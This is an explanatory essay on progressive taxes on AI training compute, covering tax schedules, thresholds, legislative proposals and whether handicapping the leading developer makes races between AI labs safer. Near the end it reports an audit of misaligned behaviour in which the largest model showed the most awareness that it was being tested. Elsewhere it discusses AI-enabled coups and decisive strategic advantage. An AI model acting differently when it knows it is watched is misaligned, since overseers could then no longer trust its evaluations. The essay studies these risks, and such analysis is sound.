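# Progressive taxes on AI training and the safety of close races

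## What a progressive AI tax is and why it could affect safety

A progressive AI tax is a tax on training AI models whose rate rises with the amount of computing used. Small developers pay little or nothing, and the companies that train the largest models pay the most, both in total and per unit of computing. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* discusses a tax on training compute among the leading AI tax proposals. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes progressive rates on corporate profits instead.

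A progressive AI tax charges the highest rate on the largest training runs. If it holds back the leading company, it may slow the most advanced and most dangerous work. It may also let rivals catch up, and a company with close rivals has less time to make its systems safe. Whether the tax makes the race between AI developers safer depends on who ends up paying it, how they and their rivals respond, and how much developers' caution depends on being ahead.

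### Training runs and training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes data. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its main stages. In pre-training, the model learns broad knowledge from enormous quantities of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, and one of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

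Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, which here means operations, not operations per second. An Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single A100 roughly 2.6 million weeks at full speed. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

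Heim and Koessler wrote about regulation, but the features they like in training compute would also be useful for a tax. A developer can estimate compute before a training run starts, and outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute also tracks what the developer spends on computing, so a rule that applies only above a high level of compute doesn't affect small developers. However, compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a rougher one to how dangerous the model is.

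There is no settled answer on which computing a tax should count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model, usually added only around 1% to the total when they wrote. The EU's AI Act also counts the later stages. Heim and Koessler note that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their advice is probably out of date, because Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A tax on pre-training alone would not cover the computing used for either.

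### Why developers can trade safety work for speed

Safety work includes training a model to behave as its developer intends (alignment), testing it for dangerous abilities, and guarding it against theft. All of this takes skilled people, chips and time that the developer could otherwise use to make the model more capable. Some training methods serve both purposes. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and where Kaplan is chief science officer, recently shifted resources from capabilities to safety. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.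 It also began moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and related projects.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI more acute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies slow down together, so that none of them gives up its commercial position.

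Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. Fudan University, relaying a report on pausing AI development, says that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially and does not achieve its safety aims, because its competitors carry on.

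Still, caution can sometimes help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down why, and reports that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so this account deserves some skepticism. But the mechanism is plausible, and where it works, competition for staff or customers improves safety.

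### How a progressive schedule works

A progressive tax is one whose rate rises with the size of what it taxes. For example, a hypothetical tax on training runs, with compute measured in arbitrary units, exempts the first 20 units and charges 3 for each additional unit.

| Size of run (units) | Tax bill | Marginal rate (tax on the next unit) | Average rate (bill ÷ size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
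| 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 1 |

The 30-unit run has 10 units above the line, so the tax is 10 × 3 = 30, an average of 1 per unit. For a run of *x* units, with *x* above 20, the tax is 3 × (*x* − 20) and the average rate is 3 × (1 − 20/*x*). The average rate approaches 3 as runs grow but never reaches it, because the first 20 units are untaxed.

The marginal rate affects whether a developer extends a run, while the average rate shows how heavy the tax is overall. A developer deciding whether to go from 30 units to 31 compares the value of the extra unit with its price plus the marginal rate of 3. A flat tax of 1 per unit would also collect 30 from the 30-unit run, but it would add only 1 to the price of the next unit, and it would collect 10 from the 10-unit run. The progressive tax therefore discourages extending the larger run three times as strongly while collecting the same amount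 from it, and it leaves the smaller run untaxed.

In the example, the higher rate applies only to the units above the threshold. This is a bracket, as in income tax, and crossing the threshold raises the bill only a little. The tax on a run of 21 units, for instance, is 3. A notch, as Slemrod (2013) uses the word in *Buenas notches*, is a point where a small change in size makes the bill jump. Shaviro (2010) gives the example of a 10% tax on the entire income of anyone who earns $100,000 or more, where earning the one cent that brings a person to $100,000 adds $10,000 to their tax bill.

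A notch in the compute schedule could be a lump charge for crossing 20 units, or it could come from applying the rate of 3 to every unit of any run that went past 20. Under the second design, a run of 21 units would owe 63 instead of 3, and a run of 100 units would owe 300 instead of 240. The notch adds 60 in both cases, which is prohibitive for a developer just over the line but a modest surcharge for one far above it.

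Taxpayers react to notches. The paper *Behavioral Responses to Notches* studies Pakistan's income tax, which applied each bracket's rate to a person's whole income. It explains that such a system gives people strong reasons to bunch just below each cutoff and leaves a gap just above it. An ordinary bracket produces much weaker bunching and no gap. Slemrod's example is Jerusalem's property tax, which in one zone in 2010 charged a higher rate on every square metre of a flat larger than 120 square metres. Slemrod had heard of people who bought two smaller flats side by side and knocked through the wall.

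AI regulation already contains something like a notch. Heim and Koessler explain that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, and that several duties then begin at once, including evaluations, incident reports and security requirements. A developer close to this threshold has a reason to stay below it, whereas a tax bracket only makes each additional unit more expensive.

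### Leaders, laggards and handicaps

The leader is the developer that is ahead in capability or has lower costs, and the laggard is the one behind. The lead is the gap between them, measured in capability or in months. A race is close when the lead is small compared with what a developer can gain by moving faster or skipping safety work. Leads in AI are currently short. Amodei writes, in a passage reposted on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), that the US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race.

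Economists study races of this kind as contests, in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover for a chance at a prize. AI development fits this description well enough, because the company that finishes second does not get back the money it spent on training. Unlike the loser of a simple contest, though, it may still have a product to sell. A competitor's effort is what it spends on winning, which here means mainly compute and research on capability.

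A handicap is any rule that puts the stronger competitor at a disadvantage, such as the extra weight the better horses carry in some races. A progressive tax on compute works as a handicap if the stronger developer also has the bigger training runs. If the leader trains on 30 units of compute and the laggard on 10, the example schedule charges the leader 30 and the laggard nothing.

### The three links from the tax to safety

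The worry about safety rests on three claims: the tax falls on the leader, this shrinks the lead, and a smaller lead lowers safety. Research on taxes, contests and AI races mostly deals with one of these claims at a time, so the full argument is inferred from separate bodies of work, and any of the claims could be wrong.

The claim that the leader pays may not hold, because the developer with the best model need not have the largest training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points to a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, some of which pushed the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training. If one unit in the example schedule stands for 10^25 operations, such a model comes to at most 10 units and owes nothing, while a run the size of Grok 4's comes to 50 units and owes 90. Better algorithms also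 let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and a finished model can improve its answers by computing for longer over each one, which a tax on training does not cover. If the tax missed the leader and fell on a less efficient rival, it would lengthen the lead.

Paying the tax does not necessarily shrink the leader's lead. If the prize is large enough, the leader may pay and train the same model on the same date. The Tax Policy Center makes a related point about AI taxes in general, which is that a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down, while a tax that greatly slows AI shrinks its own base. The effect on the lead also depends on how the laggard responds. It might push harder because it now has a better chance, or ease off because the leader has eased off. It might also outgrow its exemption. With compute growing fivefold a year, a developer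 whose runs are a fifth of the leader's would reach the leader's present size in about a year, and would then face the same marginal rate unless the threshold had risen.

The shorter a developer's lead, the less time it can spend on safety without falling behind. A leader that is twelve weeks ahead can delay six weeks for safety work and still be six weeks ahead. If its lead is only four weeks, the same delay puts it two weeks behind. Formal models of AI races build on this reasoning.

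But a company with a long lead may not use it to be cautious. It might try to get further ahead or release products sooner. It also matters who is leading. Amodei argues that a careful company has more influence on others' practices when it is in front, but concedes that being in front also speeds up the whole field. If that is right, a tax that reduced a careful leader's advantage would weaken its good influence but also put less pressure on other companies to speed up. A careless leader has no such good influence, so a tax that slowed it down might improve safety even though it brought the rivals closer together.

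## The case for taxing the largest developers more heavily

Most proposals to tax AI companies aim to make those that gain most from AI help pay for its costs, and to limit how much money and power any one company can gather. Both aims are reasons for a rate that rises with size, but they are sometimes reasons to tax different things. Neither has much to do with the race between developers.

### Ability to pay

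The usual reason for taxing the rich at higher rates is that paying $1 million is a smaller sacrifice for someone with $1 billion than for someone with $2 million. Supporters extend this reasoning to companies, arguing that a developer that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model can spare more than a university laboratory can. The Windfall Trust adds that AI companies build on public investment and collective human knowledge, so the largest beneficiaries should contribute proportionally more. Dario Amodei, whose company would pay, accepts part of this argument. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes him as saying that the inequality AI could bring would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds".

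AI companies currently pay little tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore owe no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Their owners also benefit because US law does not tax the rising value of shares until they are sold, according to the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, so if AI replaced many workers, revenue would shrink just as the need for public support grew. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a worst case from the Windfall Trust in which developed countries lose 15% of their tax revenue.

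The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes the last point. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* calculates that labour's share of US income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined, because economic growth also enlarges the tax base. Nothing like that has happened in the past 73 years. This is a good reason not to expect revenue to collapse soon, but past technologies may be a poor guide to one that can do most kinds of office work.

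More basically, ability to pay is a principle about people, and a company's size is a poor guide to its owners' wealth. A large listed company belongs partly to pension savers, while a billionaire may own a small private one. The size of a training run is an even worse guide, because it measures a company's spending rather than its earnings. A tax on training compute would collect money from loss-making developers that the corporate income tax misses, and would charge one with a huge model more than a very profitable company with small models. So ability to pay is a better argument for taxing profits, or the owners' gains, than for taxing compute.

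### Profits from market power

A rent is income beyond what a company needs to make an activity worthwhile. Suppose a developer would have built a model for a profit of $1 billion, but earns $5 billion because it has few rivals. The other $4 billion is rent, and a government could tax part of it without stopping the developer from building the model. The Windfall Trust expects AI to create a lot of rent because frontier models are expensive to train, a few companies control the chips and data centres, and a company that has automated its work can undercut one that still pays wages. The Trust thinks each industry might end up with two to ten dominant firms. A guest on the podcast Tax Notes Talk argues that AI is heading toward a winner-take-all outcome.

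A developer owes a compute tax whether or not its model makes money, so it is not a tax on rent. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, the interviewer raised a similar objection with Casar, a congressman who has proposed taxing tokens, the small units of text or other data that models process. The interviewer said many economists think taxing a business input is less efficient than raising taxes on profits.

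The companies might also pass the tax on to their customers. ITIF argues that a compute tax would make AI more expensive to use and would most discourage the smaller firms with the fewest resources. 金融界's *突发！美国拟向AI巨头加税* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, predicts that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would add a surcharge per million tokens, since their customers have few other places to go. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend taxing final users and exempting sales between businesses. Otherwise a parts maker that uses AI would pay the tax and charge its buyers more, and the cost would build up along the supply chain.

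These objections are stronger against a tax on using AI than against a tax on training it. A token tax adds to the cost of every sale, while the tax on a finished training run is the same whether the developer sells a billion tokens or a trillion. In standard price theory, a fixed cost does not change the most profitable price. If $10 was the most profitable price before the tax, it still is after the tax takes $100 million off the profit at every price. Over time the developer might train smaller models, and customers would then bear some of the tax through worse products. But a graduated tax also leaves smaller rivals untaxed, and a leader that raised its prices would lose customers to them.

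### Political influence

Large companies have more reason than small ones to seek political influence, and more money to spend on it. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to an industry. A company with half the market would gain $500 million and might be willing to spend $50 million lobbying for the rule. A company with 1% of the market would gain $10 million and would do better to let others lobby. If size brings influence and influence brings favourable rules, a company's dominance can outlast the product that created it. Ramzanali notes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power.

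AI investors and executives already fund US election campaigns. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A tax on training compute would do little to limit such spending, because investors and executives can pay for campaigns from their own fortunes. Some supporters of taxation therefore want the public to have votes inside the companies. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues for a tax paid in shares, which would give the public both revenue and a say in the largest AI firms.

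### One developer with decisive capability

The most serious worry about concentration is that one developer could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from doing what it liked. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a related danger. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A small group that controlled sufficiently capable AI could do without them, and would be in an especially strong position if nobody else had comparable systems.

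AI that does AI research makes this worry more pressing, because a lead could then grow very quickly. Suppose research speeds up tenfold once a developer's models reach a certain level, and the laggard gets there three months after the leader. By then the leader has done work that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. A progressive tax might address this worry by keeping the leading developers close together, but it would have to make the lead very short. In this example, a tax that cut the lead from six months to three would still leave the leader 30 months ahead at the old pace.

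This argument does not depend on anyone's profits, so it fits a tax on training compute better than the fairness arguments do. Of the arguments for the tax, it also conflicts most directly with the worry about close races, because it treats a smaller lead as an improvement.

### Which proposals rise with size

Of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026, only the Windfall Trust's has a rate that rises with company size. Each of the others exempts small companies and charges the rest a single rate. These include Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Casar's token tax (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*), and Representative Andrea Salinas's tax on data centres (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). 金融界 reports another from two US labour organisations, the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters.

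| Proposal | What it taxes | Who pays | Rate | Rises with size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive global profit tax | Profits | All companies | For example, 20% for a small business and 30% or more for a company earning $100 billion | Yes |
| Sanders's public stake | Company shares | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | 50% | No |
| Casar's token tax | Token value or AI revenue | Companies behind large foundation models | The higher of 2% of token value and 3% of revenue | No, but rises with unemployment |
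| Labour organisations' levy | Computing | Cloud companies with a data centre over 20 megawatts; firms spending over $10 million a year on computing | 0.5% | No |
| Salinas's data centre tax | Electricity | Data centres over 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | No |

The Windfall Trust would build its tax on an existing agreement, under which large multinationals pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they operate. It would raise this minimum, perhaps to 25%, until the biggest companies paid more than the ordinary national rate. The tax would be global because a country that taxed large companies on its own would encourage them to book their profits elsewhere. However, the current minimum does not apply to American multinationals, and most leading AI developers are American. The Windfall Trust also concedes that companies would have a strong incentive to split into smaller legal entities.

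The most common objection to all of these taxes is that they could drive business abroad. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that if the US taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere", and that he would rather have decisions about AI made in America than in China. ITIF says that AI companies are already looking at sites for data centres in Brazil and Mexico. 金融界 points out that training is especially easy to move, because pre-training does not have to respond to users in real time and could run in Iceland or Saudi Arabia. The objection is strong against a tax on chips or electricity in one country, but weaker against a tax on sales, since a company cannot move its customers, or against a tax that follows the company wherever it trains.

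Sanders's bill takes the second approach. If a foreign company bought an American AI company, the US would in many cases still treat the buyer as American, for instance when the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of the buyer. Unusually, companies would pay the tax in new shares rather than cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company. This would not directly reduce the company's training budget. But whenever it later sold shares to investors, it would have to give the government an equal number, which would make raising money more expensive.

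The bill is not graduated. A company with $201 million in AI receipts would give up the same half of its shares as the largest developer, while one with $199 million would give up nothing. Osmonbekov describes the bill as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but its text also covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics. A public commission would vote the government's shares to promote aims including public safety and fair competition, but it could not vote them in a way that coordinated rival companies' competitive conduct. Depending on how courts read that rule, the commission might be unable to use its votes to arrange a joint slowdown.

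The labour movement has not united behind the idea. Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, quotes the federation's president, Liz Shuler, as saying that ceding equity has not necessarily been its vision of an economy that works better for working people. The levy in the table may be closer to that vision, but its details are uncertain because 金融界 attributes it only to "news from Washington". 金融界 estimates that the levy would raise $1.1 billion to $1.25 billion a year, or up to $3 billion with a wider base.

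Casar's tax starts at the rates in the table when unemployment is 5% or lower, and rises with unemployment above that. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the tax covers companies that develop, sell access to or modify large foundation models, and excludes some research and nonprofit uses. Casar said in the TaxProf Blog interview that taxing the higher of two measures stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. At the starting rates, the token measure gives the higher bill only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, which could happen if it gave many of them away. A company that runs someone else's freely available model would pay only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A large developer that released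 its models for free might therefore owe little.

None of the 34 options on Ramzanali's list is a tax on training runs, but several could have graduated rates, such as taxes on AI revenue, cloud computing, digital services and windfall profits. Some opponents would rule out special AI taxes altogether. ALEC's model law, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, would bar US states from taxing AI subscriptions more heavily than comparable software.

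### Taxes on the size of a training run

None of these bills has a tax rate that rises with the size of a training run. Sanders's bill comes closest. One way for a company to fall under it is to develop, distribute or sell a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improved. But the threshold only helps determine whether the company pays, and a run a hundred times larger would not raise the rate.

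Sammet and Wale made a more direct proposal, written for an AI governance hackathon and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their tax depends on the number of parameters in a model and the amount and type of data used to train it, with an exemption for small models. In the simplest version, the tax is the number of parameters times the number of bytes of data times a constant. They set the constant at about $1.3 × 10^-16 per parameter per byte, so that the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, their figures for ChatGPT, would be $1 billion. Doubling both the parameters and the data would quadruple the tax. The computing needed to train a language model also grows roughly in proportion to parameters times data, so this is close to a tax on training compute.

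Sammet and Wale estimate that the $1 billion tax was 200 times what the training run cost, and the aim was to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), not to raise money. Above the exemption, the rate would be constant, as in a two-bracket income tax. They also consider formulas that rise more steeply with size, but prefer the simple one for two reasons. With a steeper formula, a developer could save tax by feeding in the data in several smaller batches. A steeper formula would also require the government to know which size of model is dangerous. Suppose the government sets a prohibitive tax of $1 trillion at that size, and then someone finds a way to build an equally capable model with half the parameters. The tax would still be $500 billion under the simple formula, but under a steep one it might fall to a millionth of its previous level.

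That second reason matters for a tax meant to stop dangerous models. A government that only wanted the biggest spenders to pay more could use rising rates with less risk, because it would not need to know where the danger begins.

Sammet and Wale acknowledge that their tax could protect established companies. A developer that had trained a large model before the tax began would owe nothing on it, while any challenger would have to pay the tax to train a similar one. A high exemption would help small developers, but not a challenger that needed a frontier-sized training run to compete. In a fast-moving field, the advantage would fade as old models became obsolete, but it would last longer if the leader could use its untaxed model to help build the next one.

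### Earlier taxes on size

US states taxed companies for being large long before AI. From the late 1920s, many charged chains a licence fee per store that rose with the number of stores. Indiana charged $3 a year for the first store, $10 each for the next four, $15 each for the next five, $20 each for the next ten, and $25 for every store after that. A grocer with 225 stores owed $5,443 a year, or about $24 a store, while the owner of a single store owed $3. The US Supreme Court upheld this tax in 1931.

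Two years later, in *Liggett v. Lee*, the Court considered a similar tax in Florida. It again allowed a higher fee per store for larger chains, but struck down an extra charge on chains with stores in more than one county because it saw no reasonable basis for the distinction. Justice Louis Brandeis would have upheld the whole tax. In a partial dissent that is still a classic argument against bigness, he wrote that states could use taxes to restrain large corporations, whose wealth and power he saw as a threat to equality of opportunity and democracy.

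The Court was less tolerant in 1935, when it struck down a Kentucky tax whose rate rose with a store's total sales. It reasoned that higher sales do not necessarily mean higher profits. One could say the same of training compute, although courts now give legislatures much more freedom in designing taxes.

The chain-store taxes also had drawbacks. Independent shopkeepers were among their main supporters, so the taxes partly protected existing businesses from cheaper competitors. Because the fee depended on the number of stores, chains also had a reason to replace several small shops with one large supermarket, as many were starting to do anyway.

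A more recent example is Maryland's tax on digital advertising, which the state legislature passed in 2021. It applies to advertising revenue earned in Maryland, but the rate depends on the company's revenue worldwide:

| Worldwide annual revenue | Rate on Maryland advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5% |
| Over $1 billion, up to $5 billion | 5% |
| Over $5 billion, up to $15 billion | 7.5% |
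| Over $15 billion | 10% |

Under Maryland's advertising tax, a company with $14 billion in worldwide revenue and $100 million in Maryland advertising revenue owes $7.5 million. If its worldwide revenue grows to $16 billion, the bill rises to $10 million even if its Maryland revenue stays the same. An AI tax could use the same design, with the rate set by the developer's global size and charged on local sales, so moving data centres abroad would not reduce the bill.

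The Maryland tax has been in litigation for most of its existence. A state judge struck it down in 2022, but Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in 2023 because the companies should have gone through the state's tax appeals process first. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that another part of the law, which barred companies from adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate charge, violated freedom of speech. At that point the tax itself was still in force, and companies were still challenging it in Maryland's tax court.

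Maryland's law draws heavily on the economist Paul Romer's 2019 proposal for a progressive tax on revenue from targeted digital advertising. Romer wanted the rate to rise with a company's size partly so that a dominant company could lower its bill by splitting up. This is an advantage for someone whose main concern is concentrated power. In the earlier example of a compute tax, a company with a 30-unit run owes 30. If it split into two independent companies with 15 units each, both would be under the exemption and owe nothing, but the race would have two developers instead of one.

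## Whether a tax on training compute falls on the leader

A tax that rises with the size of training runs handicaps the leader only if the leader has the larger runs. That used to be fairly safe to assume. But in December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's Claude models from that year, including some at the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, an older and less capable model.

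Anthropic has a reasonable claim to be the leader. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's statement, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scores 179.4 on the company's own index of capabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. The comparison may favor Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

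However, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that they may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also guesses that the training run Anthropic has put off until January will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which would be three times as many as Grok 4 used.

Even the developers have trouble predicting how large their runs will be. Willison (2025) posted a writer's note saying that Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as smaller than a 10^26 model but expected future models to be much bigger. According to 机器之心, Kaplan now thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

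### How a smaller run can produce a better model

A developer with better algorithms or data gets more capability out of each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the gains at the frontier may be quite different. But a leader needs to be only four times as efficient as a rival to beat it when the rival's runs are three times as large.

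Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one, also weakens the link between a model's capability and the size of its training run. A leader can train one very large model and sell smaller models distilled from it, whose own runs look modest. A laggard can distil from the leader's model and catch up without a large run of its own. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out the cost of R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from.

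Reinforcement learning can matter more than the size of the base model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 at predicting text after pre-training, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scores 137. A tax on pre-training alone would encourage developers to build smaller base models and put them through more reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that a limit on pre-training would have this effect, and that the resulting models would be less safe. Anthropic audited four models for misaligned behaviour, all from the same round of post-training. Their scores improved steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). The evidence is preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

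Developers use most of their compute for things other than final training runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and answering customers' requests. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Even if a single training run cost $500 million, it would account for only about 5% of that. So if Anthropic owed little under a tax on training runs, that would not mean it had little compute.

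Finally, a tax on training does not cover the compute a model uses when it runs. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving as they use more compute per task, even well beyond the most they used per task in training.

### A case in which the tax widens the lead

The example schedule exempts the first 20 units of compute in a training run and charges 3 for each further unit. Suppose a unit costs 3 before tax, the leader trains on 10 units, and the laggard trains on 30. The leader's methods are four times as efficient, so the laggard would need 40 units to match the leader's model. Their training budgets are fixed at 30 for the leader and 90 for the laggard.

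The leader owes nothing and trains the same 40-unit model as before. The laggard can now afford only 25 units instead of 30, at a cost of 75 plus 15 in tax. If the laggard's runs grow fivefold a year, the tax lengthens the leader's lead from about 2.1 months to 3.5 months, an increase of about six weeks.

A flat tax of 1 per unit would have cut both runs by a quarter and left the leader's relative advantage unchanged. The damage comes from the exemption, which covers all of the leader's run but only part of the laggard's.

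Changing the exemption would not make the tax favor the laggard. If the exemption were only 5 units, the leader would owe 15, or 1.5 per unit, and the laggard would owe 75, or 2.5 per unit. As long as the rate rises with the size of the run, the developer with the larger run pays an average rate at least as high as the other developer's.

It is hard to say how often an efficient leader will have the smaller training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger runs. In an illustration with invented numbers, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A leader with such techniques has a strong reason to train large models too. But a laggard may rely on size because it has few other advantages.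 A passage in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* describes xAI this way, and Elon Musk says the company is training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

### Fixed thresholds

Even if the leader has the largest run, a fixed tax threshold handicaps it only for a while. Suppose the leader's run starts at 30 units and the laggard's at 10, and both grow fivefold a year while the threshold stays at 20.

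| Year | Leader's run | Leader's average rate | Laggard's run | Laggard's average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | 2.60 | 50 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 750 | 2.92 | 250 | 2.76 |

Within two years the exemption is too small to matter, so the tax is nearly flat and hardly favours the laggard any more. It is also much heavier for both developers.

Actual runs may not grow so quickly, but the number of models above any fixed threshold is likely to rise fast. In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow, and the table gives its median forecasts. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last counts only that year's new ones.

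| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The forecast's 90% intervals for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It extrapolates from models released between 2017 and 2023, and assumes that the total compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year. If more developers follow Anthropic in keeping runs small, fewer models will cross the thresholds. But a fixed threshold would single out the leader for long only if the forecast were very wrong. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is three models above 10^28, which is a thousand times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

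Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise regulatory thresholds. Better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, which favors a lower threshold, while cheaper computing brings less wealthy developers above the threshold, which favors a higher one. These reasons conflict badly for a tax meant to handicap the leader. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That makes sense for safety rules, which ought to cover every dangerous model. A tax with a threshold of 10^25 would cover more of Anthropic's models, but also those of many companies far behind it.

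### Thresholds relative to the largest run

The threshold could instead be a fraction of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning suggest, for example, that a regulator could look at the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model within a factor of ten of it. The number of new models covered would then stay at around 15 a year. Similarly, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

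A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would spare small developers, but it would do little to separate the leader from its closest rivals. With a marginal rate of 3, the tax would average 2.7 per unit on the largest run and 2.63 on a run four-fifths as large. The threshold would have to be only slightly below the leader's run to handicap the leader against a close rival. Even a threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover six to eight new models a year, by Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

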